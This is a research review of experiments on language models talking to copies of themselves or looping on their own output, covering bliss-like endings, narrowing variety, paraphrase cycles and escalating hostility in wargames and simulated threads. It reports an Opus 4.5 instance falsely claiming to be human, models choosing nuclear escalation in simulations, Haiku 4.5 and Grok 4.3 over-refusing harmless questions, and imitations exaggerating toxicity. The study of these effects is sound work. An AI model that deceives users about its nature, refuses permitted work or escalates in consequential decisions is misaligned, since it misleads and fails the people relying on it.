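
| Model | Compression ratio |
|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.5 and 12.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.3 |
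| GPT-5.2 | 10.9 and 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.7 and 11.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.3 |

Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee, often repeated itself word for word, so its place at the top makes sense. The order near the bottom means little because Sonnet 4.5's two results are 1.6 apart, more than half the range from Gemini 3 Pro to Opus 4.5. Each file also holds several conversations along with their labels, so a model that says similar things in separate conversations gets a higher ratio even if no single conversation is repetitive.

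Conversations that end very differently can also have similar compression ratios. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3 235B have nearly the same ratio in one set of runs, and the contracts that GPT-5.2 ends with compress about as well as the silences that Opus 4.5 ends with.

### Seven models in late 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no section on open-ended self-interactions, and neither does its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Newer numbers come from outside the company.

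In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations between two instances of each of seven models. The prompt told each instance that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent with complete freedom, and every conversation opened with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read each transcript and assigned it to one of six phases. The fourth phase is the emergence of gratitude. The last two, spiritual or meditative convergence and "symbolic compression", count as bliss.

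Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B reached bliss in the first half of the conversation and stayed there, so the pattern is not specific to Anthropic's models. A Gemini pair ended by exchanging the word "Presence" in brackets. A Qwen pair began with "How are you today?" and ended with "Forever in the quiet." The pattern isn't universal, since Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in the earlier phases.

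The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic found no bliss in 200 conversations per model. The main reason is probably a difference in how bliss is defined. In the example that Lopez-Sola and colleagues give, the Sonnet instances write of gratitude and "peaceful silence", without the capital letters and celebratory symbols in Anthropic's later description. Sonnet 4.5 may still show a quieter form of bliss that lacks these features. The Lopez-Sola prompt is also more suggestive, since it invites the instances to follow any direction "that calls to you".

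The phase scale measures only progress toward bliss, so it also misses conversations that become narrow and very odd without becoming spiritual. In the Grok 4.3 example, the instances invented a lawsuit about a flood and followed it through hearings, a dismissal and an appeal over sanctions, with message after message starting "Let's stay inside the flood docket". On the scale, this conversation is still in the first phase, "initialization", which suggests that hardly anything happened.

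In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' experiments, whether a conversation reached the bliss attractor depended on the model and the opening message. Three of the seven models mostly didn't reach it. With the same prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached it in all five conversations that began with "Hello!" but in none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem. These results make it hard to accept their suggestion that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not the characteristics of a particular model or prompt. The researchers base this on the finding that models reach the same region of embedding space from different starting points.

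The researchers also put each finished conversation into the model's context and then sent the model harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and biology. The models with room to improve gave safe answers more often than before, with large gains for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and almost none for GPT-4.1 nano. On this test, rapturous language did not make the models less safe. The spiritual content may have had little to do with the improvement, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. Grok 4.3 improved too, but it also refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

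Haiku 4.5 reacted differently. After 60 messages with a copy of itself, it declined all 42 questions of a survey about its view of the world, on the grounds that the conversation had shown how little it could know about its own nature. Without that conversation in context, it answered all 42. The exchange had made the model's usual caution more extreme, but had not made it blissful or hostile.

### Where the endings fall on variety and intensity

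Nobody has scored all these endings for both variety and intensity, so the placements in this table are rough judgments based on the transcripts and counts.

| Ending | Examples | Variety | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic affirmations and rows of symbols | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 | Very low | High |
| Meditative phrases and silence | Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B | Very low | High in theme, quiet in tone |
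| Single emoji | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Very low | Low |
| Circular talk about ending | Mythos Preview | Low in meaning, higher in wording | Low to moderate |
| Endless work on a plan | GPT-5.2, GPT-4o | Low | Low |
| One invented lawsuit | Grok 4.3 | Low | Moderate |
| Techno-spiritual word salad | Grok 4.1 Fast | New words, familiar themes | Very high |

Nearly all of these conversations have low variety, but high intensity is less common. Grok 4.1 Fast is the clearest candidate for conversation that is both varied and intense, though whether it counts as varied depends on the measure. Its invented words would raise a vocabulary count, but its files compress slightly better than those of most of the leading models, which suggests underlying repetition.

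The second row is the hardest to classify because "[Presence]" or "[Silence]" on its own can be read as calm. Anthropic and Lopez-Sola et al. could both be right about Sonnet 4.5 if one looked for excitement and the other for spiritual content.

### How far the set-up shapes the results

Five conversations per model are enough to notice a strong tendency, but not to estimate how often it occurs. Opus 4.1 reached Anthropic's bliss ending in 32% of conversations. A test with five conversations would miss that ending about one time in seven (0.68 to the fifth power is 0.145). An ending that occurs half the time would appear in all five conversations about 3% of the time, and would then look like a fixed property of the model. Anthropic's samples of 200 give much better estimates, with a margin of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points on the 32%, but they cover only one company's models.

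The seed prompts are a larger problem. Phrases such as "Go wherever feels right" sound a little like the start of a meditation class, and a model that continues text in a matching style might carry on in that vein. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found some evidence for this when they surveyed models about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The prompt alone moved the answers part of the way toward where they stood after a full conversation. But farewell loops also follow a bare "Hello there.", and GPT-5.2 got stuck even when its topic was climbing. So the seed can probably explain some of the spirituality, but it explains the repetition poorly.

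The labels are also uncertain. Anthropic does not explain how it assigned conversations to topics and endings. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used one Claude model to judge transcripts from several models, including its own. They noticed that it could mistake a long goodbye for bliss, because both consist of short, repeated messages. They therefore counted a conversation as reaching the final phase only if it had spent at least four consecutive checks in the gratitude phase or beyond before it froze. This rule excludes conversations that go straight from small talk to goodbyes, but it may still let through those in which the instances thank each other warmly for a while and then keep saying goodbye.

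Similar results from different companies' models are also weaker evidence than they seem. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that the models share training text and similar post-training methods, and that some descend from others through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. For models trained after May 2025, the training text may also include some of the widespread online discussion of the bliss transcripts.

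Finally, many of the instances recognize that they are talking to another AI. Mythos Preview opens one conversation by noting that someone has set up two AI models to talk to each other. Newer models may be better at noticing this without a hint. When Anthropic asked models to tell real users' messages from imitations written by a model, the more capable ones did better, and detection improved faster with capability than imitation did. The test was easier than spotting a copy in mid-conversation, since the judge could compare a real and a fake transcript side by side. But if an instance recognizes its partner as an AI, the conversation may partly show how the model expects two AIs to talk.

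The recognition can also fail. Near the end of one conversation between two instances of Opus 4.5, one said that it had been the human all along and thanked the other for a remarkable exchange. Its message began with a label that seems to mark a human's turn in Claude's training format, so the model may have started writing the rest of a transcript instead of replying. A researcher continued the conversation and asked whether it had been a human all along, and the model said yes. It said it was Claude only after the researcher told it to answer directly whether it was human or Claude.

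## Experiments that measure loss of variety in closed loops

Most free conversations between copies seem to lose variety, but that judgment comes largely from reading transcripts of 30 to 60 messages. Kong and colleagues measured the loss over conversations of up to 1,000 rounds. Other researchers have measured it in simpler closed loops, in which a model repeatedly rewrites or continues a text without a partner. Comparing the two kinds of experiment helps separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of looping.

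### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong and colleagues told each of the three copies in its prompt that it existed in an infinite space with no constraints or rules. In every round, the copies acted in random order and wrote up to 200 tokens each. A separate referee model checked whether each message addressed the other copies. If it did, the script passed the message on and the others reacted. The longest runs lasted 1,000 rounds, with three runs for each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4.

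The researchers computed one embedding for every ten rounds of text. The average distance between embeddings from the last 500 rounds and the embedding of the first ten was only 0.192 (95% confidence interval 0.165 to 0.220). The distance grew quickly at first and then levelled off. In the second half of the runs it grew by 0.0011 per 100 rounds, which is not significantly different from zero.

Vocabulary kept growing throughout. In the last 200 rounds, the instances introduced 0.70 new words per 100, twice the rate expected by chance.

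The conversations moved away from their openings, but not far. The late text was 0.192 from the opening, about the same as the distance between clusters when Kong and colleagues grouped each model's stretches in the same runs by similar embeddings. The centers of those clusters were 0.162 apart on average. Distances between single messages are a worse comparison, though they reached 0.458 by the 92nd message in a separate analysis of four models. The embedding of a ten-round stretch averages out the differences between many messages, so any two stretches tend to look alike.

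### Staying near the opening and narrowing

A conversation can stay close to its opening without becoming less varied, so its distance from the opening isn't enough to show a loss of variety. The Vendi score and a topic model are more direct tests.

To calculate the Vendi score, Kong and colleagues repeatedly drew ten 16-token snippets from the first third of each run and ten from the last third. The effective number of distinct snippets in each ten fell from 7.16 to 6.96, a drop of 0.020 on the normalized scale, with a confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.038. The drop is probably real, but it is so small that it is hard to call a collapse.

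A topic model groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates each topic's share of a text. Kong and colleagues fitted one with 20 topics and converted the shares p in each ten-round stretch into an effective number of topics, exp(−Σ p log p). This number is 1 for a stretch about a single topic and 2 for a stretch split evenly between two. The topic rows in the table compare the first 100 rounds with the last 100.

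| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct snippets in ten (Vendi) | 7.16 | 6.96 |
| Effective number of topics | 2.38 | 1.65 |
| Share of the leading topic | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Topic change between neighbouring stretches | 0.165 | 0.103 |

The topic result is the better evidence that these conversations narrow. It uses only word counts, so it doesn't depend on an embedding, and it held for all 60 combinations of number of topics and random starting point tested. The Vendi score may also have had little room to fall, because two fragments of about a dozen words can differ a lot even when they come from the same discussion. Most of the movement happened early, so the first third of a run already contains a good deal of settled text.

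Another of the paper's measurements is less convincing. Kong and colleagues listed the rarest and the most common words in the first 40 rounds of a 200-round run and checked which ones still appeared in the final ten. They found 92% of the common words but only 17% of the rare ones, which they interpreted as an erosion of rare vocabulary. But a word used once every 40 rounds would appear in only about a quarter of ten-round stretches even if nothing changed, so much of the gap between 92% and 17% would exist without any narrowing.

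### The comparison with Reddit

Human discussions may also stay on topic, so the figures need a human comparison. Kong and colleagues picked six questions at random from r/AskReddit, a forum where users answer open questions, and had four models discuss the same questions in groups of three. The models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers kept 20,000 tokens from each discussion and divided them into windows of 200.

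The average distance from the first window was 0.507 for human text and 0.367 for model text, and it was greater for human text on all six questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four models, stayed closest to its opening, at 0.282. The human discussions also became slightly more varied as they went on, with a rise of 0.025 in the normalized Vendi score, while the models' score fell by 0.015.

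Part of the difference may arise because many people on r/AskReddit answer the same question, often without replying to one another, whereas the three instances read and answer each other's messages. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the difference only to 0.126. But the model groups never had more than three speakers, so this adjustment relies heavily on the formula the researchers assumed.

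The timing of the gap is a stronger reason to doubt that repeated exchange causes it. In a larger comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, the second comment was already 0.690 from the first, while a model's second message was only 0.283 from its first. By message 92, the distances were 0.748 and 0.458, so the gap had shrunk from 0.41 to 0.29. Three speakers with the same weights and nearly the same prompt naturally sound alike, and most of their similarity can't be a result of the conversation because it was already there by the second message.

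### Few runs and an unusual prompt

The 1,000-round results come from 15 runs, three per model. This gives only three pairs of runs to compare for each model, so claims about whether separate runs end up alike are especially uncertain. In a check with 200-round runs, the standard error of the distance between runs averaged 0.066 with three runs per model and 0.033 with six.

Small samples weaken the paper's negative results too. Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of change, from adjusting the temperature to retraining for diversity, and none reliably restored variety in coherent conversation. Most of these tests had three runs per model. When Phi-4 ran in AutoGen, an existing framework for conversations between agents, its average distance from the opening rose by 0.200 compared with the standard script. That increase is larger than the 0.192 in the main result, but it was not statistically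 significant (p = 0.06), so a test like this can't rule out smaller changes.

The AutoGen runs, however, reached an average distance of 0.228 across four models, fairly close to the usual figure. The referee and its routing rules are therefore less likely to have caused the limited movement.

The prompt is also unusual, since few people would run three assistants in an infinite space with nothing to do. Because it stays in context, it may keep pulling the text back toward where it began.

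A test with GPT-4-mini is consistent with such a pull. Every 30 rounds, the researchers added unrelated passages to the instances' prompts. The conversations moved away and then returned, and outside these interruptions their average distance from their opening was 0.203. But returning was easy because the passages appeared only in the prompt and were not stored in memory, so a lasting change of subject would be a harder test.

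### One instance talking to itself

Kong and colleagues also ran a single instance that read its own earlier output and wrote another message in each of 200 rounds, using the same memory system. The prompt was the same except that it no longer mentioned other individuals. Distance from the opening again rose and then levelled off, and it did not differ significantly for any of the four models from the runs with three instances. The clearest difference was that vocabulary grew much less in the monologues.

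The plateau therefore does not require agreement or flattery between speakers. A model that rereads its own text may reach it alone. A partner could still make the narrowing worse by speeding up the loss of topics, even if the plateau stays where it is. The comparison cannot rule this out because it covers distance from the opening, vocabulary and distance between runs, but not the effective number of topics, which was the better sign of narrowing.

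### Which way the conversations move

Conversations that lose variety can still move in a particular direction. To look for such movement, Kong and colleagues built scales from pairs of opposite words, such as a scale from emotional warmth to detachment. For each pair, they subtracted the embedding of one word from the embedding of its opposite to get a direction in the embedding space, then averaged the directions from several pairs to make a scale. They compared where text from the first 30 rounds and the last 30 rounds fell on each scale.

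All four models in this analysis shifted from statements toward questions, perhaps because assistants often end a reply by asking what the user wants next. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 became warmer in tone, while GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached. Two models moved toward individualism and two toward collectivism.

A shift toward warmth on this scale is weak evidence of rising intensity, because the scale doesn't measure how strong the feeling is. Polite thanks and ecstatic declarations of unity could both make a text score as warmer. The analysis also leaves out GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the two frontier models in the long runs.

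The models also remain distinguishable from one another. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written a passage, where a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the average probability it assigned to the true author ranged from 0.72 for GPT-4-mini to 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5. The clusters followed no common order from early to late, whereas the bliss conversations of Claude Opus 4 tended to pass through the same phases. This suggests that a conversation can narrow without following a fixed sequence.

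### Texts passed down a chain

If looping alone can narrow a model's output, the narrowing should also appear without conversation. Perez and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 50-step transmission chains, each starting from a text written by a person. Every instance in a chain had the same task, which was to rephrase the text it received without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran five chains for each of 20 source texts with each of six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. These models are now old, so the study is mainly useful for its design.

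Toxicity changed fastest, soon approaching zero in almost all chains even though the starting texts varied widely. Positivity kept much of its original spread when the instances rephrased, but under freer instructions it changed more and tended to end higher. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened the texts, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini lengthened them. Reading difficulty often changed little in the first step and then greatly over the following ones.

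This is narrowing between chains, since texts that began far apart came to resemble each other. They also became less toxic. A text that began rude was unlikely to still be rude after 50 steps, and even less likely to have become ruder.

Perez and colleagues fitted a line for each trait, and the strength of the pull is one minus that line's slope. A strength of 1 means the original text has no influence left. The pull was strongest when the model was told to continue the text, weaker when it was told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when it was told to rephrase it.

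This is to be expected, because an instance that continues a text passes on only its own continuation, so the original drops out of the chain after one step. Taking inspiration also permits big changes, while rephrasing requires the instance to preserve what it received. A further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction gave confirmed the pattern. Higher temperature strengthened the pull for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing, where the model already had the most freedom.

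The study also compared two base models with their post-trained versions. Toxicity and positivity moved toward nearly the same levels with and without post-training, although post-training seemed to strengthen the pull on toxicity. Some of the mildness may therefore come from the base model.

Single replies were a poor predictor of how a chain would develop. When instances took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step but much more toxic by the ninth.

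*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) extends the design to translation, including chains that pass through several languages and models. The chains distorted information, but controlling the temperature and restricting the prompt reduced the distortion. This agrees with the weak pull that Perez and colleagues found for rephrasing, since in both cases a model with less freedom stays closer to the original. Distortion is different from loss of variety, though, because a chain can get the facts wrong without making texts more alike.

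### Paraphrases that alternate

A paraphrase can change the wording as long as it keeps the meaning, so repeated paraphrasing is a good test of whether a model keeps finding new ways to write the same thing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English texts for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous version. The models tended to alternate between two wordings instead of producing new ones.

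In one example, GPT-4o mini repeatedly paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a way for a minority in the US Senate to block a vote. The seventh version called it a "safeguard", the eighth a "protection", and the ninth a "safeguard" again. The ninth version was nearly identical to the seventh.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their periodicity score compares each version with the one two steps earlier:

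τ = 1 − average distance between version i and version i − 2

A score of 1 means that every second version is identical. English sentences scored 0.60 with Llama 3 70B, 0.83 with GPT-4o mini and 0.86 with Qwen2.5 7B. A direct paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, so two unrelated rewordings would score far lower. A loop that barely changes the text could also score high. The researchers ruled this out by comparing every version with every other. Even-numbered versions resembled one another more than they resembled odd-numbered ones.

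These are near-repetitions, so they are limit cycles only in a loose sense. But each version became highly predictable from the one before it. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between, settled at 1.19 for GPT-4o mini on longer texts. A value of 1 would mean that every token was certain. Predicting a version from the one after it was difficult at first but became about as easy as predicting forward.

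Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. When the model has to reword B, it is likely to produce something close to A, which is fluent and has the right meaning. Other reversible tasks gave similar results. With paragraphs, the score was 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.83 for clarifying, 0.86 for polishing, 0.87 for translating back and forth, and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style.

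Another test supports this explanation. When the next version had to differ from the last two versions instead of only the last one, the model began to cycle through three wordings, so the stricter rule lengthened the cycle but didn't end it. The goodbye loops between chat assistants may persist in a similar way, since an instance that avoids its last farewell can still return to an older one, but nobody has tested this.

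The cycle also continued when the prompt switched randomly among four options and when the model rotated among GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the alternation continued until the text became nonsense. The changes in this table weakened the cycle by different amounts. The last three changes listed edited 5% of the text after every step.

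| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping the positions of words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Synonyms probably do little because the model is already exchanging synonyms at every step. Changes to structure are harder for it to absorb.

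The script also favoured repetition by keeping the most probable of the ten candidates the model wrote for each version. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Choosing the least probable one weakened it further, but the meaning drifted. A normal self-interaction samples one reply per turn, which is closer to a random choice, so its cycles may be weaker.

### Paraphrase and negation in the same model

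Tacheny compared two instructions by running each in a loop on a small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B. Both loops started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and ran for 50 steps. One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping the meaning exactly. The other was to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

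Tacheny classifies a loop by the clusters its texts form. A contractive loop forms a single lasting cluster, an oscillatory loop forms several recurring clusters, and an exploratory loop forms no stable pattern. A cluster is a series of consecutive texts in which each has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before, and all stay within a set distance of the cluster's center. The method tolerates up to two violations in a row.

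The paraphrasing loop was contractive. Each sentence had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 with the one before it, and similarity to the opening sentence levelled off at about 0.75. When clusters were limited to a distance of 0.2 from their center, steps 0 to 18 formed one cluster and steps 21 to 50 formed another. A wider limit merged the two.

This fits the alternating paraphrases that Wang and colleagues found. They compared characters, whereas Tacheny compared meanings, and the meaning hardly changes when a loop switches between "safeguard" and "protection".

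The sentence about music also became grander. By step 50 it had grown from 11 words to 27 and described "a profound, shared emotional experience that knows no geographical boundaries". The instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning. This is a single run, and nobody scored the sentences for intensity, but it looks like a small example of a loop in which the meaning settles while the language becomes more emotional.

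In the negation loop, similarity between neighbouring sentences mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and Tacheny's method found no clusters. Tacheny classed the loop as exploratory, but the published transcript suggests that it alternated between two opposing views. From step 20 to step 50, every even-numbered sentence describes reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered sentence describes it as fixed or ordered. For example, order governs every moment at step 47, chaos reigns at step 48, and order prevails again at step 49.

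The negation loop alternated between two opposite claims. The method can't detect this because a cluster requires each text to resemble the one immediately before it. Comparing each sentence with the one two steps earlier, as Wang and colleagues did, would be a simple way to check for it. The loop also narrowed in subject, leaving music within three steps and then staying with abstract claims about mind, truth and reality, although the request for an abstract negation probably contributed to that.

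The experiment still shows that an instruction can change how a loop behaves, since one loop stayed close to its previous sentence and the other repeatedly negated it. But with one model, one opening sentence and one published run per instruction, it can't establish that repeated negation prevents narrowing.

### Loops of images and captions

Some closed loops alternate between images and text. One model describes an image, another generates a new image from the description, and the first model then describes the new image. These loops differ from self-interactions because they use two different models and lose, at each step, whatever the description leaves out.

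Closed loops can settle quickly. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), similarity between consecutive images was generally above 0.75 from the second step onward. Happy faces were the main exception when the loop started from text. High similarity between consecutive images means that a loop is changing less at each step, but separate loops could still settle on very different images.

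*Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed loops that began with photographs of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples or fire hydrants. It detected an average of between 1.6 and 2.0 cycles per category, in which the loop returned to similar images. Loops that started with toilets were the most stable by its similarity measures, but from the tenth generation onward, fewer than 40% of their images contained a toilet. Fire hydrants disappeared at a similar rate, even though those loops were among the least stable. Successive images in a loop can therefore remain similar after the original subject has disappeared.

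## Experiments in which hostility, risk or intensity rises

Texts that started out toxic became milder in the transmission chains that Perez and colleagues ran. In other experiments, threats, insults or risk-taking increased. Apart from the free conversations in which copies of Grok turned explicit, most of this evidence comes from set-ups that give the speakers a rival, a hostile participant or a risky decision. The speakers aren't always copies of one model. A rise could come from the scenario, the partner or the exchange itself, and only some of the experiments make it possible to distinguish these causes.

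### Eight countries played by one model

Rivera and colleagues' 2024 wargame is close to self-interaction because one model plays all eight countries in each simulation. Each country has its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, every country picks actions from a list of 27, and a language model then summarizes the state of the world for all of them to read the next day. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three starting scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

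*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base, the only one without training on human feedback, escalated most. These models are now several generations old.

Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version with a small model, Mistral 7B, to see whether simple changes could calm it. They ran each version ten times.

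| Version | Average score per country | Score on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | 11.1 |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 6.7 |
| Prompt to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 6.5 |

A prompt to weigh objectives against the risk of provoking others lowered the average to 4.61. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%.

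The de-escalation prompt states the result the researchers wanted, so its success partly shows that the model follows instructions. It also shows how much aggression depends on wording, since fewer than 50 extra words in a prompt of about 1,800 more than halved the score. The changes made the countries less aggressive overall, but they still became more aggressive as the game went on. In all three versions in the table, the last day's score was about twice the average.

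Nuclear actions were rare even with the original prompt. Each country took about 32 actions per game, of which an average of 0.08 were nuclear. That is roughly six nuclear actions across all ten games. There were none with the de-escalation prompt.

The score could rise even if the countries don't provoke one another, because a country whose aims require a stronger army might build one whatever its neighbours do. Researchers could test this by replacing seven of the countries with a fixed script and checking whether the eighth still escalates.

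### Nuclear crises between two leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the stated intention. The actions form a ladder of 30 steps, but the models received only their descriptions, not their numbers.

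| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

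At least one side chose an action at 450 or above in 95% of the 21 games, which must mean 20 of them. The exception was GPT-5.2 playing against itself.

Eighteen of the games were between different models, so they provide little evidence about exchanges between copies. Each model played its own copy only once, and those three games used different scenarios.

| Copies | Scenario | First nuclear step | Length |
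|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A rising power challenges a declining one | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | Allies watch to see who backs down | Turn 6 | 40 turns, the maximum |
| Gemini 3 Flash | A race for minerals with a deadline | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Claude's turn 4 was probably only an announcement, although Payne describes it as nuclear use. The GPT-5.2 copies never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, so their "first nuclear step" on turn 6 can only mean an announcement. On turn 5, one Claude copy still described both sides as only signaling, and then chose several tactical strikes (725). A turn later, a Claude copy went up to 850. The length of the Gemini game is also uncertain, because Payne quotes a 16th turn from it.

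Each model played its own copy only once, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the scenario. The scenario clearly matters, since GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. GPT-5.2 never played its own copy under a deadline, so its calm game doesn't show that two copies are generally calm together. The partner may matter too, since a game between GPT-5.2 and Claude in the same alliance scenario reached 575.

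The simulation's rules also favor escalation. When a leader chooses an action at 125 or above, there is a 5 to 15% chance that an "accident" moves it one to three steps up the ladder, never down, and the opponent can't tell that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of games and caused two of the three full nuclear wars. The models did little to de-escalate, since none ever chose any of the eight concessions below 0.

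After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time. The other 75% includes opponents who stayed at the same level, so this figure doesn't establish a gain above 1. Estimating the gain would require the size of each response, and the ladder's numbers are a poor basis for that because they only rank the actions. For example, a threat against cities at 850 isn't twice as severe as an actual nuclear strike at 450.

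### Hostility that persists in a thread

A single hostile participant can make the others more hostile. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) simulated Reddit threads about politics in which copies of GPT-4o mini replied to a real post. The first copy to reply was told to be hostile in one version of the thread and constructive in the other, while the remaining copies had the same neutral prompt in both. The researchers ran 200 such pairs and used a classifier to score every message except those by the first copy, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

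In a chain four messages deep, the copies with the neutral prompt averaged 0.269 after a hostile first reply and 0.001 after a constructive one. The two versions differed only in the instructions given to the first copy, so that copy's hostility caused the increase. The effect depended on what the later copies could read.

| What later copies read | Increase in average toxicity | Toxicity of the final message |
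|---|---|---|
| The whole thread | 0.268 | 0.143 |
| Only the message they answer | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| That message and a running summary | 0.168 | 0.147 |

In all three cases the final message was less toxic than the average, so on average the hostility faded. It almost vanished when each copy saw only the previous message, and it lasted longer when the thread or a summary still included the original insult. In the gain model, this means the gain is below 1 and rereading slows the decline.

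A chain of four messages may, however, be too short to show slow growth. Scores also varied widely around the average. With the whole thread in view, one message in twenty scored about 0.93 or higher, so a few threads may have escalated while most calmed down.

The increase in hostility also depended on the shape of the thread. It was 0.107 in a branching thread and 0.025 in a very wide one. When the hostile copy kept replying, the increases rose to 0.225 and 0.060 respectively.

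Wang and colleagues focused mainly on the summaries, all of which scored below 0.5, the usual threshold for toxicity. Yet the messages that followed the hostile versions averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 for the neutral versions. A summary can leave out the insults and still describe a bitter argument. However, these copies also read the message they were answering, so the summary may not explain the whole difference.

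The test with summaries alone should settle whether hostility spreads through summaries, but its numbers conflict. The average increase was only 0.012, yet the top 5% of messages scored at least 0.68, which alone would bring the average to at least 0.034. Rewriting hostile messages before the summarizer read them nearly eliminated the difference, whereas rewriting the finished summaries left more than half of it. That fits the idea that summaries carry hostility, but rewriting the messages also removed the insults from the thread.

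Hostility can also prolong an argument. In *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025), debates between two civil agents took 9.4 arguments on average, and debates in which one agent was condescending and rude took 11.8. Mangold didn't measure whether the civil agent became rude too, and excluded debates with an openly cruel agent because safety filters led to too many refusals.

### Agents that exaggerate their persona

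If a model exaggerates the style it receives, an exchange between its copies could have a gain above 1. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, tested for this exaggeration by having six models imitate 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US presidential election. The models received only a score for the user's political leaning in one version, and the user's biography and 30 of their posts in the other. They then replied to a post that the real user had also answered.

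With the 30 posts, the imitations became more accurate in one respect and more extreme in others. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users matched their politics 95% of the time, up from about 45%, but its replies for neutral users were neutral only 13% of the time, down from 71%. In most cases, the models' replies were more toxic than the typical post among the 30 examples, and replies from Google's models were often more toxic than any of them. Mistral used emoji and hashtags each in more than 49% of its replies, compared with about 13% and 4% of the real replies. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in the real ones.

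The imitations were also more repetitive. In small samples of equal size, a model's replies used a more varied vocabulary than human ones, but in large samples the human vocabulary was more varied. The models kept repeating the same slogans and symbols, so their output was narrower and more intense than the original.

A model can exaggerate the toxicity of its examples even if the gain is below 1. Suppose the examples have an average toxicity of 0.2 and the reply scores 0.3. In the gain model, next x = c + g·x, this result fits c = 0 and g = 1.5, in which case toxicity would keep rising. It also fits c = 0.25 and g = 0.25, in which case toxicity would settle at about 0.33. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare users with different levels of toxicity. If the gain is above 1, the gap between user and imitation should widen as the users get more toxic.

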